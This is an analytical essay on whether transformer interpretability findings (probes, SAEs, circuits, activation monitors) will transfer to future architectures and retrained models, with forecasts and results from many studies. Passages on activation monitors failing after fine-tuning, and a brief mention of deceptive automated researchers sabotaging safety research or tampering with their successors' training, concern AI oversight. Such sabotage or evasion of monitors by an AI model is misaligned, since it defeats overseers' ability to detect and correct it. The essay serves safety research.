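People who know the transformer well have been too quick to expect its replacement. Aidan Gomez, who co-invented it and now heads the AI company Cohere, was interviewed in *CEO of Cohere Aidan Gomez on Scaling Limits Emerging* (2025), an episode of Redpoint's podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to TubeGraph's summary, he said that in 2018 he would have put the chance of still using transformers seven years later "pretty close to zero". This is his recollection, not a forecast recorded at the time, so it may exaggerate how confident he was.

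Aidan Gomez had expected state space models to replace transformers. Researchers then found that they could add the useful components of state space models to transformers, which removed the immediate need to switch. In *Lessons from Aidan Gomez*, Buteau attributes to him the more general view that researchers tend to add new ideas to the transformer instead of replacing it.

K3 fits that pattern, but it also shows that "absorb" is an incomplete description. If developers replace one kind of layer at a time, a transformer can turn into something else without anybody announcing a successor. Gomez was wrong about a sudden replacement, but he may have been right about a gradual one, depending on whether the strict or the broad sense is the right test.

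The same ambiguity affects the best-known bet on the subject, between the machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model will still be the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which simulates the wager, have put Frankle's chances at 56% and, later, 64%. On a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters gave 98%.

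Neither figure deserves much weight, since one comes from play money and the other from very few people. The Metaculus figure looks closer to the truth if "Transformer-like" is meant broadly. Every highly ranked open model in the table would then qualify except Zamba2, which is small and was never a contender, and no closed laboratory has announced a break with attention. If the term is meant strictly, nobody outside those laboratories can be sure whether their models qualify. A win for Frankle would support premise 1 only a little, because almost everyone now expects transformers to survive until 2027. It would not bear on premise 3.

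### Reasons to expect transformers to stay

Dubach argues that the transformer beat earlier recurrent networks because it ran well in parallel on graphics processors, and that any successor has to do the same. Chips, compilers and serving software have since developed around the transformer. Fichtl and colleagues call this ecosystem inertia and cite it as one reason switching is costly.

Moonshot ran into this kind of lock-in with prefix caching. Companies that serve language models use prefix caching to store the computation for an opening that many requests share, so they don't have to repeat it. This is easy with ordinary attention, because the stored keys and values can be reused for any number of opening tokens. A running state that blends all the earlier tokens can be reused only if it was saved exactly where the shared opening ends. Moonshot therefore wrote a new caching method for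 vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, to go with the release. Lock-in delays a change and makes it more expensive, but a company that expects a large saving will still make the change.

Interpretability tools add a little to the lock-in. A developer that checks its models with SAEs trained on a residual stream, or with visualizations of attention heads, would have to rebuild or revalidate some of those checks for a new design. That extra work would influence a choice between two designs of similar quality, but it would hardly outweigh a large difference in cost. Moonshot still changed both the attention and the residual stream of its flagship model.

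There are also mathematical reasons to keep some attention. A model that relies only on a fixed-size state can't store an unlimited number of facts, so it will fail some tasks that require recalling an arbitrary detail from a long text. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves that certain tasks that require finding similar documents in a collection are impossible for any sub-quadratic model, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard certain problems are to compute. A transformer with a single layer and a single head can do them. This result supports keeping a few full-attention layers, as K3 did, but not using full attention in every layer.

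Engineers have reduced the transformer's main drawback, the memory and computation it needs for long contexts, without abandoning attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that compress each group of tokens into one entry and then attend to only some of the entries. In V4.1-Flash, the part of the KV cache that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens therefore take under a gigabyte, compared with roughly 390 gigabytes at the first model's rate. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. These savings weaken the strongest commercial argument for a new architecture.

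### Reasons to expect a change

Long contexts still favour designs with a fixed-size state. Agents that work for hours read far more text than they write and need to keep most of it available. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier findings that linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention once the context reaches about 8,000 tokens, which is short for an agent. It also tests a hybrid with five linear layers for every sliding-window layer and no full-attention layers. A frontier model of that type would use the same amount of memory however long the text became, and would be further from the 2017 design than K3 is.

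Fichtl and colleagues found that alternatives to transformers had gained most ground on phones and other devices with little memory, where small models have less room for inefficiency. They also found that Samba, which combines Mamba with sliding-window attention, and the recurrent model RWKV-7 beat some transformers of similar size. This is weak evidence about the first transformative systems, which will almost certainly run in data centres, but small devices do keep several rival designs in use.

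Continual learning could force a larger change. Today's language models generally lose what they have worked out once it leaves their context, unless they save it as text or a developer retrains them. Titans, a design from 2024, has a memory module that stores surprising information while the model is running. Its results so far are for small models, such as the 760-million-parameter version in the survey's benchmark table. If transformative AI requires lasting memory and text files are a poor substitute, a design descended from Titans is a plausible successor to the transformer.

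Several prominent researchers doubt that the current approach is enough. Gomez told Redpoint that the belief in scale alone was breaking down, and that he badly wanted a new architecture within five to ten years. Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on their predecessors. Lukasz Kaiser, another inventor of the transformer, is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do, according to Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the years from 2026 onward a new age of research after an age of scaling.

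If these doubts are right, transformative AI will take longer and will be less likely to use a transformer, which is the correlation the argument depends on. But better training methods could supply what is missing without a new architecture. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer for this reason, expecting researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of architecture. DeepSeek's latest release is evidence against that expectation, since the company reported many changes to its architecture and no new algorithms in the later stages of training.

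Dubach goes further and claims that theorems prove a limit on what transformers can do. The theorems are real, but they don't favour the existing alternatives. On standard assumptions, a transformer that answers in a single pass cannot track a changing state over an unlimited sequence, but Fichtl and colleagues point out that state space models such as Mamba belong to the same complexity class. A transformer can also compute more when it writes out intermediate steps. Such results may eventually matter for choosing between designs, but they give little reason to expect Mamba to replace transformers.

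### A rough baseline

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 for estimating how much longer something will last when one knows little except its age. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the thing's lifetime. If it has lasted *t* years, it will last at least *x* more years only if the present falls within the first *t*/(*t* + *x*) of its total lifetime. The probability of this is:

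P(lasts *x* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The rule gives it a 9/14 chance, about 64%, of lasting five more years, and a 9/24 chance, about 38%, of lasting fifteen. It has a 27% chance under the rule of lasting until 2050, the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of an expert panel.

These figures support premise 3 and give premise 1 only moderate support, but the rule uses no information specific to transformers. It is probably too pessimistic about the next two or three years, at least for transformers in the broad sense, because developers plan large training runs well in advance and every highly ranked open model is still transformer-like in that sense. For periods of fifteen years or more, the rule is harder to improve on because there is hardly any better evidence.

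### Whether automated research would bring change sooner

Gott's rule is based on calendar years. If new architectures depend on research effort instead, a short timeline may still contain a lot of architectural change, particularly if it is short because AI has taken over much of AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect transformative AI to arrive early for this reason. On their account, AI systems would contribute most to research just before the critical systems appear, when a change of architecture would most weaken premise 1.

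The rule can account for the objection if *x* instead stands for how many years' worth of research, at today's ordinary pace, would happen before arrival. The middle column below uses a factor of 1.7, which is how much Lifland and colleagues infer AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The factor of ten is made up.

| Calendar years until arrival | Ordinary pace | 1.7 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
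|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 31% |
| 5 | 64% | 51% | 15% |
| 15 | 38% | 26% | 6% |

At the ordinary pace of research, transformers have an 82% chance of persisting for two years. That falls only to 73% at today's estimated pace, but to 31% at ten times the ordinary pace, which is lower than their chance of persisting for fifteen years without any acceleration. A large enough speed-up could therefore make transformers less likely to persist until transformative AI if it arrives quickly through automated research than if it arrives slowly through human research.

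A tenfold speed-up would probably not last the whole two years, however. If research ran at 1.7 times the ordinary pace for eighteen months and ten times for the last six, the two years would contain about 7.6 ordinary years of research, and the transformer's chance of persisting would be 54%. The growth of the field lowers the estimate, though. Many more people work on architectures now than in 2017, so the transformer's nine years amount to fewer years of research at the current pace. If they amount to five, its chance of lasting two more ordinary years is 71% instead of 82%.

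All this assumes that faster research produces new architectures at the same rate as other results. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. These percentages don't measure how much of the work concerned architecture or how much faster research was going overall.

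Most public examples of AI improving AI are refinements of existing designs, including two that Dubach describes. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, made one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip) 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AutoResearch, a short script that the researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has an agent edit a model's training code, run five-minute experiments and keep the changes that help. The agent found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models and reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. Gains like these can entrench the transformer, since a new architecture has to beat one that keeps getting more efficient to train.

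AI models that optimise kernels can also help a new architecture compete. A new kind of layer tends to run slowly until engineers have written good kernels for it, which has been part of the transformer's advantage. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Moonshot also gave several models up to 24 hours each on kernel tasks that included K3's new attention and residual designs, and K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5. If the company's own results hold up, a new architecture will soon need far less human engineering before anyone can test it fairly.

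An automated search has already designed an architecture used in a released model. STAR, a method from 2024, describes many kinds of sequence layer in one mathematical framework and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find combinations that do well on chosen targets, such as memory use or speed on a particular device. Fichtl and colleagues report that STAR produced the architecture of LFM2, a small model for phones and similar devices, with slight modifications. STAR recombines layers from a space that people defined, which falls short of an AI system inventing a successor to attention. Nobody appears to have documented a comparable case in a frontier model, though a closed laboratory would have little reason to publish one.

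The history of linear attention suggests where automation could save time. Researchers introduced the basic idea in 2020 and a delta-rule version in 2021. Gated versions followed, and in 2025 Moonshot tested its own in Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters. K3, with 2.8 trillion, came out the next year, and Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. The idea took about six years to get from a paper to a near-frontier model, but the final scale-up took only about one. Automated researchers might drastically shorten the work that came before the scale-up. They would find it harder to shorten the scale-up itself, because a large training run takes time and scarce chips no matter who designed the model.

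Partial changes can happen faster. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, with sparse attention in the 24 layers that had used full attention. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the company built it by training K3 further. Other researchers have converted trained transformers to recurrent designs without repeating the original training. An automated laboratory could therefore alter a model's architecture several times in the year before transformative AI, although each change would probably keep much of the previous model.

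The objection also matters less to people who worry about the automated researchers themselves. These systems would exist before any new architecture they design, and in short-timeline scenarios they would be close descendants of current models. If they were deceptive, they could sabotage safety research or tamper with the training of their successors. Transformer-specific methods would then be useful on the first seriously dangerous systems, even if the system that later transforms the economy has a different architecture.

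The estimates below are judgements that adjust Gott's rule for this evidence. For transformers in the broad sense, the range for two to three years is above the rule's figure because of what developers are already building. The range for about five years runs from just below the rule's 64% to well above it. The range for over fifteen years is below the rule's 38%, to allow for faster research. For transformers in the strict sense, no range goes above the rule's figure.

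| Time until transformative AI | Transformer-like in the broad sense | Transformer-like in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years | 85–95% | 50–75% |
| About 5 years | 60–80% | 35–60% |
| Over 15 years | 15–35% | 5–25% |

Premise 1 is likely to hold in the broad sense if transformative AI arrives within about three years, and still likely, but less so, if it takes five. In the strict sense, its probability is not much above 50%, because several strong open models already don't meet the strict definition and the closed ones may not either. Projects on the residual stream or feed-forward layers can use the estimates in the broad column, with some allowance for new residual designs. Projects on how attention heads look up particular tokens should use the strict column, even for arrival in 2028.

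## Whether findings hold for later transformers

Under Premise 2, today's findings will apply to the first transformative systems if those systems are transformers. But developers can change a model's size, data and training method without changing its architecture, and each change can alter what the model does internally. Sometimes they train an existing model further, as Moonshot did to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. When they instead start again from random weights, findings about the old model are much less likely to hold for the new one.

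### Further training of the same model

The most direct tests use probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which have not yet had chat or reasoning training. The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, where harmless requests use the same alarming words as harmful ones, such as "kill" for both a Python process and a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model that developers had made from the same base. The reasoning model was trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1.

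The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models. On the successors, the AUC never fell by more than 0.011 and sometimes rose. On prompts from other sources, it never fell by more than 0.015.

The probes kept working even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score is *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation vector and *w* and *b* are fixed. Moving *x* at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged, and some of the rotation probably came from such movement.

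AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, though, and a working monitor also needs a threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when run on the base models, and 38–68% when run on the reasoning models. A company that reused such a probe without resetting the threshold would block more harmless requests.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much larger losses. Duan trained four kinds of monitor on two small chat models, froze the monitors, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models, at six layers and with five random seeds. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, and in about 14% it left the monitor with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counted as failure.

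The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duan's most stable monitor was built from XSTest, the dataset Tsatsos used for training, and had a large drop in only 8% of cases. The monitor for private information had a large drop in 57% of cases, and one built from other data to detect harmful requests had a large drop in 36%. Tsatsos may therefore have tested an unusually durable probe.

Neither study covers the long reinforcement learning that companies now use to train reasoning models. Tsatsos looked at a few models trained by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations had hardly changed. That is encouraging, but frontier companies may train for much longer.

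Results for SAEs are also mixed. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who used an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct the chat version's activations. This SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. The same approach worked poorly on a small Gemma model. In 2026 Andrey Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. An SAE may therefore still reconstruct activations accurately even when some of researchers' labels for its features have become misleading.

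### Models trained from scratch

Researchers cannot simply reuse a probe on a model trained from scratch, even one of the same width. The two models may encode the same information along different directions, so the probe's weight for entry 500 of the activation vector may be wrong for the new model.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get round this by comparing each input with a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. They join the residual-stream activations from every layer into one long vector *g*(*x*) and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor *a*ᵢ:

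*r*ᵢ(*x*) = arccos[ *g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*ᵢ) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*ᵢ)‖) ]

Every model gives the same number of angles, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label any examples for it.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over chance, but the results varied a lot. In predicting the right answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the AUC went from 0.962 to 0.959. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so only 58% of the advantage over chance remained. Some transfers failed even though a new probe could detect the same property well in the target model. The TruthfulQA result may matter more for safety than the MMLU result, because the TruthfulQA task is closer to what a lie detector would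 have to do.

These models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about whether findings would carry over to a frontier model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested an even smaller increase in scale, moving probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but needed retraining for code and for identifying languages.

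Circuits raise a further problem, because a model can keep an ability while the components that produce it change. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that this happens even within a single training run. For instance, some induction heads later become heads that help the model learn a task from examples in the prompt.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers can get different features even from a model that hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, varying only the random seed for the SAEs' initial weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

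The missing 70% may matter less than it sounds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Many of the unstable features responded to rare surface patterns and had little effect individually. Groups of unstable features also tended to span the same subspace from one run to the next. Two SAEs can divide the same subspace into different features, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper.

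This is reassuring about how a model handles ordinary text, but less so about rare dangerous behaviour, because a feature that matters in only one conversation in a million would contribute almost nothing to average performance. If a second SAE trained on the same model doesn't recover a supposed deception feature, researchers have little reason to expect that feature in the next model.

### Unfamiliar inputs

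Later models will also receive inputs that today's researchers have not tested, such as the records of long agent tasks. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often become less effective on tasks that are related to the ones used to make them but not the same. A vector that reduces toxic language on a benchmark may fail on new slang. The user gets no warning when this happens, because the model keeps producing text.

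Monitors can fail in the same way. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. With the model unchanged, the same threshold caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset.

Some probes still work on a dataset they weren't trained on. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes trained on MMLU questions were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They reached 67.77% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74% on GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning on 19 of the new questions raised these figures by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Nineteen questions may be too few to show what more training could add. The change of input was also fairly mild, since both datasets have four answer choices.

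### Activation patching in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts layers complicate patching, one of the field's basic methods, because a patch can change which experts the router picks later. *What Gets Activated* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The router multiplies the token's vector *h* by a weight matrix *W*, converts the results into probabilities, softmax(*Wh*), and keeps the experts with the highest probabilities. As *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) explains, the layer then sets the other experts' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to one.

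Suppose a researcher patches an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt. In the example below, the scores are made up and the router picks two of four experts.

1. Before the patch, a later router gives experts A, B, C and D scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1. It picks A and B, with weights of 62% and 38%.
2. The researcher overwrites an activation in an earlier layer, which changes the vector that reaches this router.
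3. The scores become 2.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 0.1. The router now picks A and C, with weights of 60% and 40%.
4. Expert C adds its output to the residual stream in place of B's, and routers in still later layers may change their choices too.
5. The answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The researcher can't tell how much of the movement came from the information in the patched activation and how much from running different experts.

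Patching an ordinary transformer also changes later computations, but usually more smoothly. Here B and C had almost the same score, so a small change replaced one whole network with another.

A researcher can separate the effect of rerouting from the rest of the patch's effect by repeating the patch with the original experts and routing weights held fixed. Suppose the patch moves the model's score for Paris from 3 points below its score for Rome to 1 point above it, a change of 4. If the change is only 2 when the routing stays fixed, the other 2 points depended on rerouting. This separation is imperfect, because the fixed version may send an expert a vector that the router would never have sent it.

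*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to control which experts run. The method sets the scores of chosen experts just above the highest score and those of unwanted experts just below the lowest, and the model then selects experts as usual. The promoted experts all end up with equal scores, so a researcher who wanted to isolate the effect of a patch would also have to restore the original routing weights.

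Finding a whole circuit is harder. A router has 28 possible combinations of experts in each layer if it picks 2 of 8, and about 370 billion if it picks 6 of 256. Most of these combinations won't matter for a given behaviour, but researchers don't know in advance which ones will.

### The cost of repeating the work

Researchers don't need old results to carry over if they can cheaply produce new ones. The cost depends greatly on the method. One of the most expensive is the cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, which makes it easier to trace a computation through the model. For a model with *L* layers and vectors of width *d*, and with *e* times as many features as dimensions in each layer, the number of parameters is:

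*N* = ½ *e d*² (*L*² + 3*L*)

With 40 layers, a width of 4,000 and *e* = 32, this comes to about 440 billion parameters. Doubling both the depth and the width raises it to 6.8 trillion, more than twice the size of Kimi K3. Barez and colleagues put the computing time for Gemma-2-9B at about 3,844 hours on H100 graphics processors, which a large company could easily afford, but they consider frontier models out of reach. The result may also be unfaithful to the original model. When transcoders fully replaced the feed-forward computations of an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half the prompts.

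Researchers can sometimes trace circuits without training a replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average value and checked whether the model still chose the right verb for a singular or plural subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Their method estimates each neuron's importance with one backward pass, compared with ten for the baseline method. They also repeated an earlier transcoder study of how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state capital, and found similar steps.

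That result is good evidence that researchers can repeat some analyses on a new transformer with little effort. But the tasks were simple, and an 8-billion-parameter model without mixture-of-experts layers is very different from the largest current systems.

Monitors can also be easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the original probe could be used on the mapped activations. In a test of 216 cases, 111 monitors needed repair. The map repaired all of them by Duan's standard, which required recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing it back above 0.70. In a smaller check, retraining a probe with labels recovered a median of 98% of the loss. In most cases, then, fine-tuning had moved the information without destroying it.

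Both kinds of repair depend on someone noticing that the monitor needs checking. Retraining also needs reliable labels. People can label a request as harmful, but they may not know when a highly capable model is deceiving them, and that is when safety researchers most want a probe to work.

### What short timelines protect

Of the five kinds of output, tools built for transformer parts and the software written around them gain the most value from short timelines. For example, a program that holds expert choices fixed during a patch could work on many new mixture-of-experts models.

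A short timeline does much less to preserve results about one model than results about transformers in general. A probe or feature dictionary may remain useful if the first transformative system is a further-trained version of a model that researchers have already studied. If developers train that system from scratch, researchers will have to establish most such results again. General methods, general hypotheses and research skills depend less on the architecture, so they benefit less from a short timeline. Even a general method such as patching can need substantial changes for a new kind of transformer, such as a mixture-of-experts model.

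Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for tools but too strong for findings about particular models. For those findings, the number of times developers train a new model from random weights matters more than the number of years that pass. Two years of very fast AI development could make more of them obsolete than five years of slower development, even if every new model is a transformer.

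## How much carries over to a different architecture

Under Premise 4, findings about transformers lose much of their value once the architecture changes. Researchers have already seen one such change, when transformers displaced recurrent and convolutional networks. Since 2024 they have also tried interpretability methods developed for transformers on newer recurrent designs, mainly Mamba. Those experiments are more direct evidence of how much carries over, but nearly all of them used small models.

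### What survived the move to transformers

Before the transformer, recurrent networks read text one token at a time, updating a hidden state at each step, while convolutional networks processed images by sliding small filters across them. Researchers studied the internals of both. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to studies such as Jeffrey Elman's in 1991, in which he followed a small recurrent network's hidden state as it read a sentence word by word. Other researchers in the 1990s converted trained recurrent networks into finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

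The general methods and ideas carried over well to transformers. Besides probing and sparse coding, transformer researchers inherited the idea of a circuit, which Chris Olah and colleagues developed in 2020 on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. One of their circuits combined detectors for windows and wheels into a detector for cars. The network then spread its car feature across neurons that mostly responded to other things, such as dogs. Olah's team called this superposition, and two years later Anthropic researchers developed the observation into a more general hypothesis.

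Feature visualisation was the main tool of that period, but it did not become the main tool for studying language models. A researcher starts from a noisy image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active, until the picture shows what the neuron responds to. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts in the same way, so people who study language models usually collect real passages that strongly activate a feature. Findings about particular vision neurons, such as InceptionV1's curve detectors, were no use for language models either.

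That second loss is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because the subject matter changed too. Curve detectors would have been useless in a convolutional language model as well. The move from recurrent to transformer language models is a better comparison. The particular neurons that Karpathy's team found in recurrent networks did not carry over, but it remained true that a network trained only to predict text can develop structure that people can interpret.

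Transfer was probably somewhat harder than it looks in hindsight, because people remember the methods that survived and forget the ones they dropped. Rebuilding methods for transformers also took years. The main work on induction heads appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer, and sparse autoencoders reached models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024. A larger field with AI assistance should adapt to the next architecture faster. But if a new architecture appears one year before transformative AI, methods that could carry over in principle may not be ready in time.

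### How induction heads helped the transformer's rivals

Findings about transformers have also helped people design other architectures. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why state space models still predicted text less well than transformers. They drew on work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that induction heads and similar mechanisms account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its context.

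Fu's team gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears twice in a string of 30 symbols, and the model must repeat whatever followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models.

| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
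|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. Like attention, it computes queries *Q*, keys *K* and values *V* from its input, but it passes them through two state space models:

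output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The inner model, SSM_shift, holds the last few tokens. When "2" arrives, SSM_shift still holds the previous token, "a", and the first multiplication passes "2" into SSM_diag, which can store it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs "2".

The new layer also helped on real text. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0 (lower means better next-token prediction), compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the two earlier state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6.

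Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites H3 and a later model called Based as cases where the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) describes Based, which combines linear attention with sliding windows, and measures how much recall a model gains as its memory grows. Potts may give the induction-head work slightly too much credit. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) attributes the associative recall test to Olsson's team, but Fu's team cited a separate source for it. The induction-head work mainly gave people a reason to think that such small, low-compute tests would predict performance on language.

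An induction head is part of a transformer, but researchers came to require the same function from models without attention. This usefulness is easy to overlook if one asks only whether a tool will run on the next architecture. Mamba grew out of the same line of research as H3, so researchers had selected its predecessors partly for their ability to copy and recall, which makes its similarities to transformers less surprising. A design developed by another route might have less in common with transformers.

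### How Mamba works

Mamba has a residual stream like a transformer's, but no attention heads and no separate feed-forward layers. It repeats a single kind of block, which does the following at each position, leaving out some nonlinear functions:

1. It reads the stream and projects it into two wider vectors.
2. A short convolution mixes the first vector with those from the few positions just before it.
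3. A state space model adds the result to a running state and reads an output from that state.
4. The block multiplies this output by the second vector, which acts as a gate, and adds a compressed version to the stream.

The third step carries information over long distances. For one channel, it computes:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ + *Dx*ₜ

Here *x* is the input, *h* is the state and *y* is the output. *A* sets how much of the old state is kept, *B* sets how strongly the new token affects the state, and *C* sets what the model reads out from it. Older state space models used the same *A*, *B* and *C* for every token. Mamba computes them from the input, mainly through a step size Δ, with *A* = exp(−Δ*a*) and *B* = Δ*b*.

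Suppose the state is a single number, 5, the new input is 3, and *a* and *b* are both 1. With a Δ of 0.01, *A* is 0.99 and the new state is 4.98, so the token barely changes it. With a Δ of 2, *A* is 0.14 and the new state is 6.68, of which 6 comes from the new token. Mamba can therefore skip a filler word or store a name by changing Δ.

Repeatedly substituting the first equation into the second, and leaving out the *D* term, gives the output as a sum over earlier tokens *s*:

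*y*ₜ = Σₛ *C*ₜ(*A*ₜ*A*ₜ₋₁ ⋯ *A*ₛ₊₁)*B*ₛ*x*ₛ

The factor in front of *x*ₛ resembles an attention weight, with *C* as the query and *B* as the key. Ameen Ali and colleagues used this resemblance in 2024 to extract attention-like maps from Mamba. The maps are harder to read than a transformer's because every channel has its own map and the convolution blends neighbouring tokens before the weights apply.

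### Transformer methods on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another modern recurrent design. They repeated each method from the beginning on the new model instead of reusing a finished probe or steering vector from a transformer, so their results are about whether the methods carry over, not whether the findings do.

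Researchers computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and a stated wish to survive, and compared their effects in two non-transformer models, Mamba and RWKV, with their effects in transformers. Mamba and its comparison transformer, BTLM, had about 3 billion parameters each and the same pretraining data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either. RWKV, with 7 billion parameters, responded less than a Llama 2 transformer for some behaviours, but its responses were more consistent.

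Researchers can also steer recurrent models through their recurrent state, which ordinary transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues added a vector to that state once, just before RWKV answered, and the model then told its story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked only slightly better than steering just one, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

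Their second method was the tuned lens, which trains a small linear map at each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. The predictions improved with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers. This makes sense because the method requires only a stream to which each layer adds its output. Probes on convolutional image classifiers partly inspired the method, so the idea has now worked on three kinds of network.

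The third experiment is the most relevant to safety. Paulo's team trained Mamba and BTLM to answer incorrectly when a prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", to see whether the activations still revealed the right answer. The average AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and from 0.52 to 0.75 for BTLM, depending on the type of probe. A detector for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76–0.82) than on BTLM (0.81–0.85).

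Moving to Mamba therefore did not reduce the probes' average performance. The probes were not very good on either model, though, and they were close to chance on modular arithmetic, which neither model could do well. A model trained to make mistakes at the word "Bob" is also a much easier case than one that conceals something to further its own goals.

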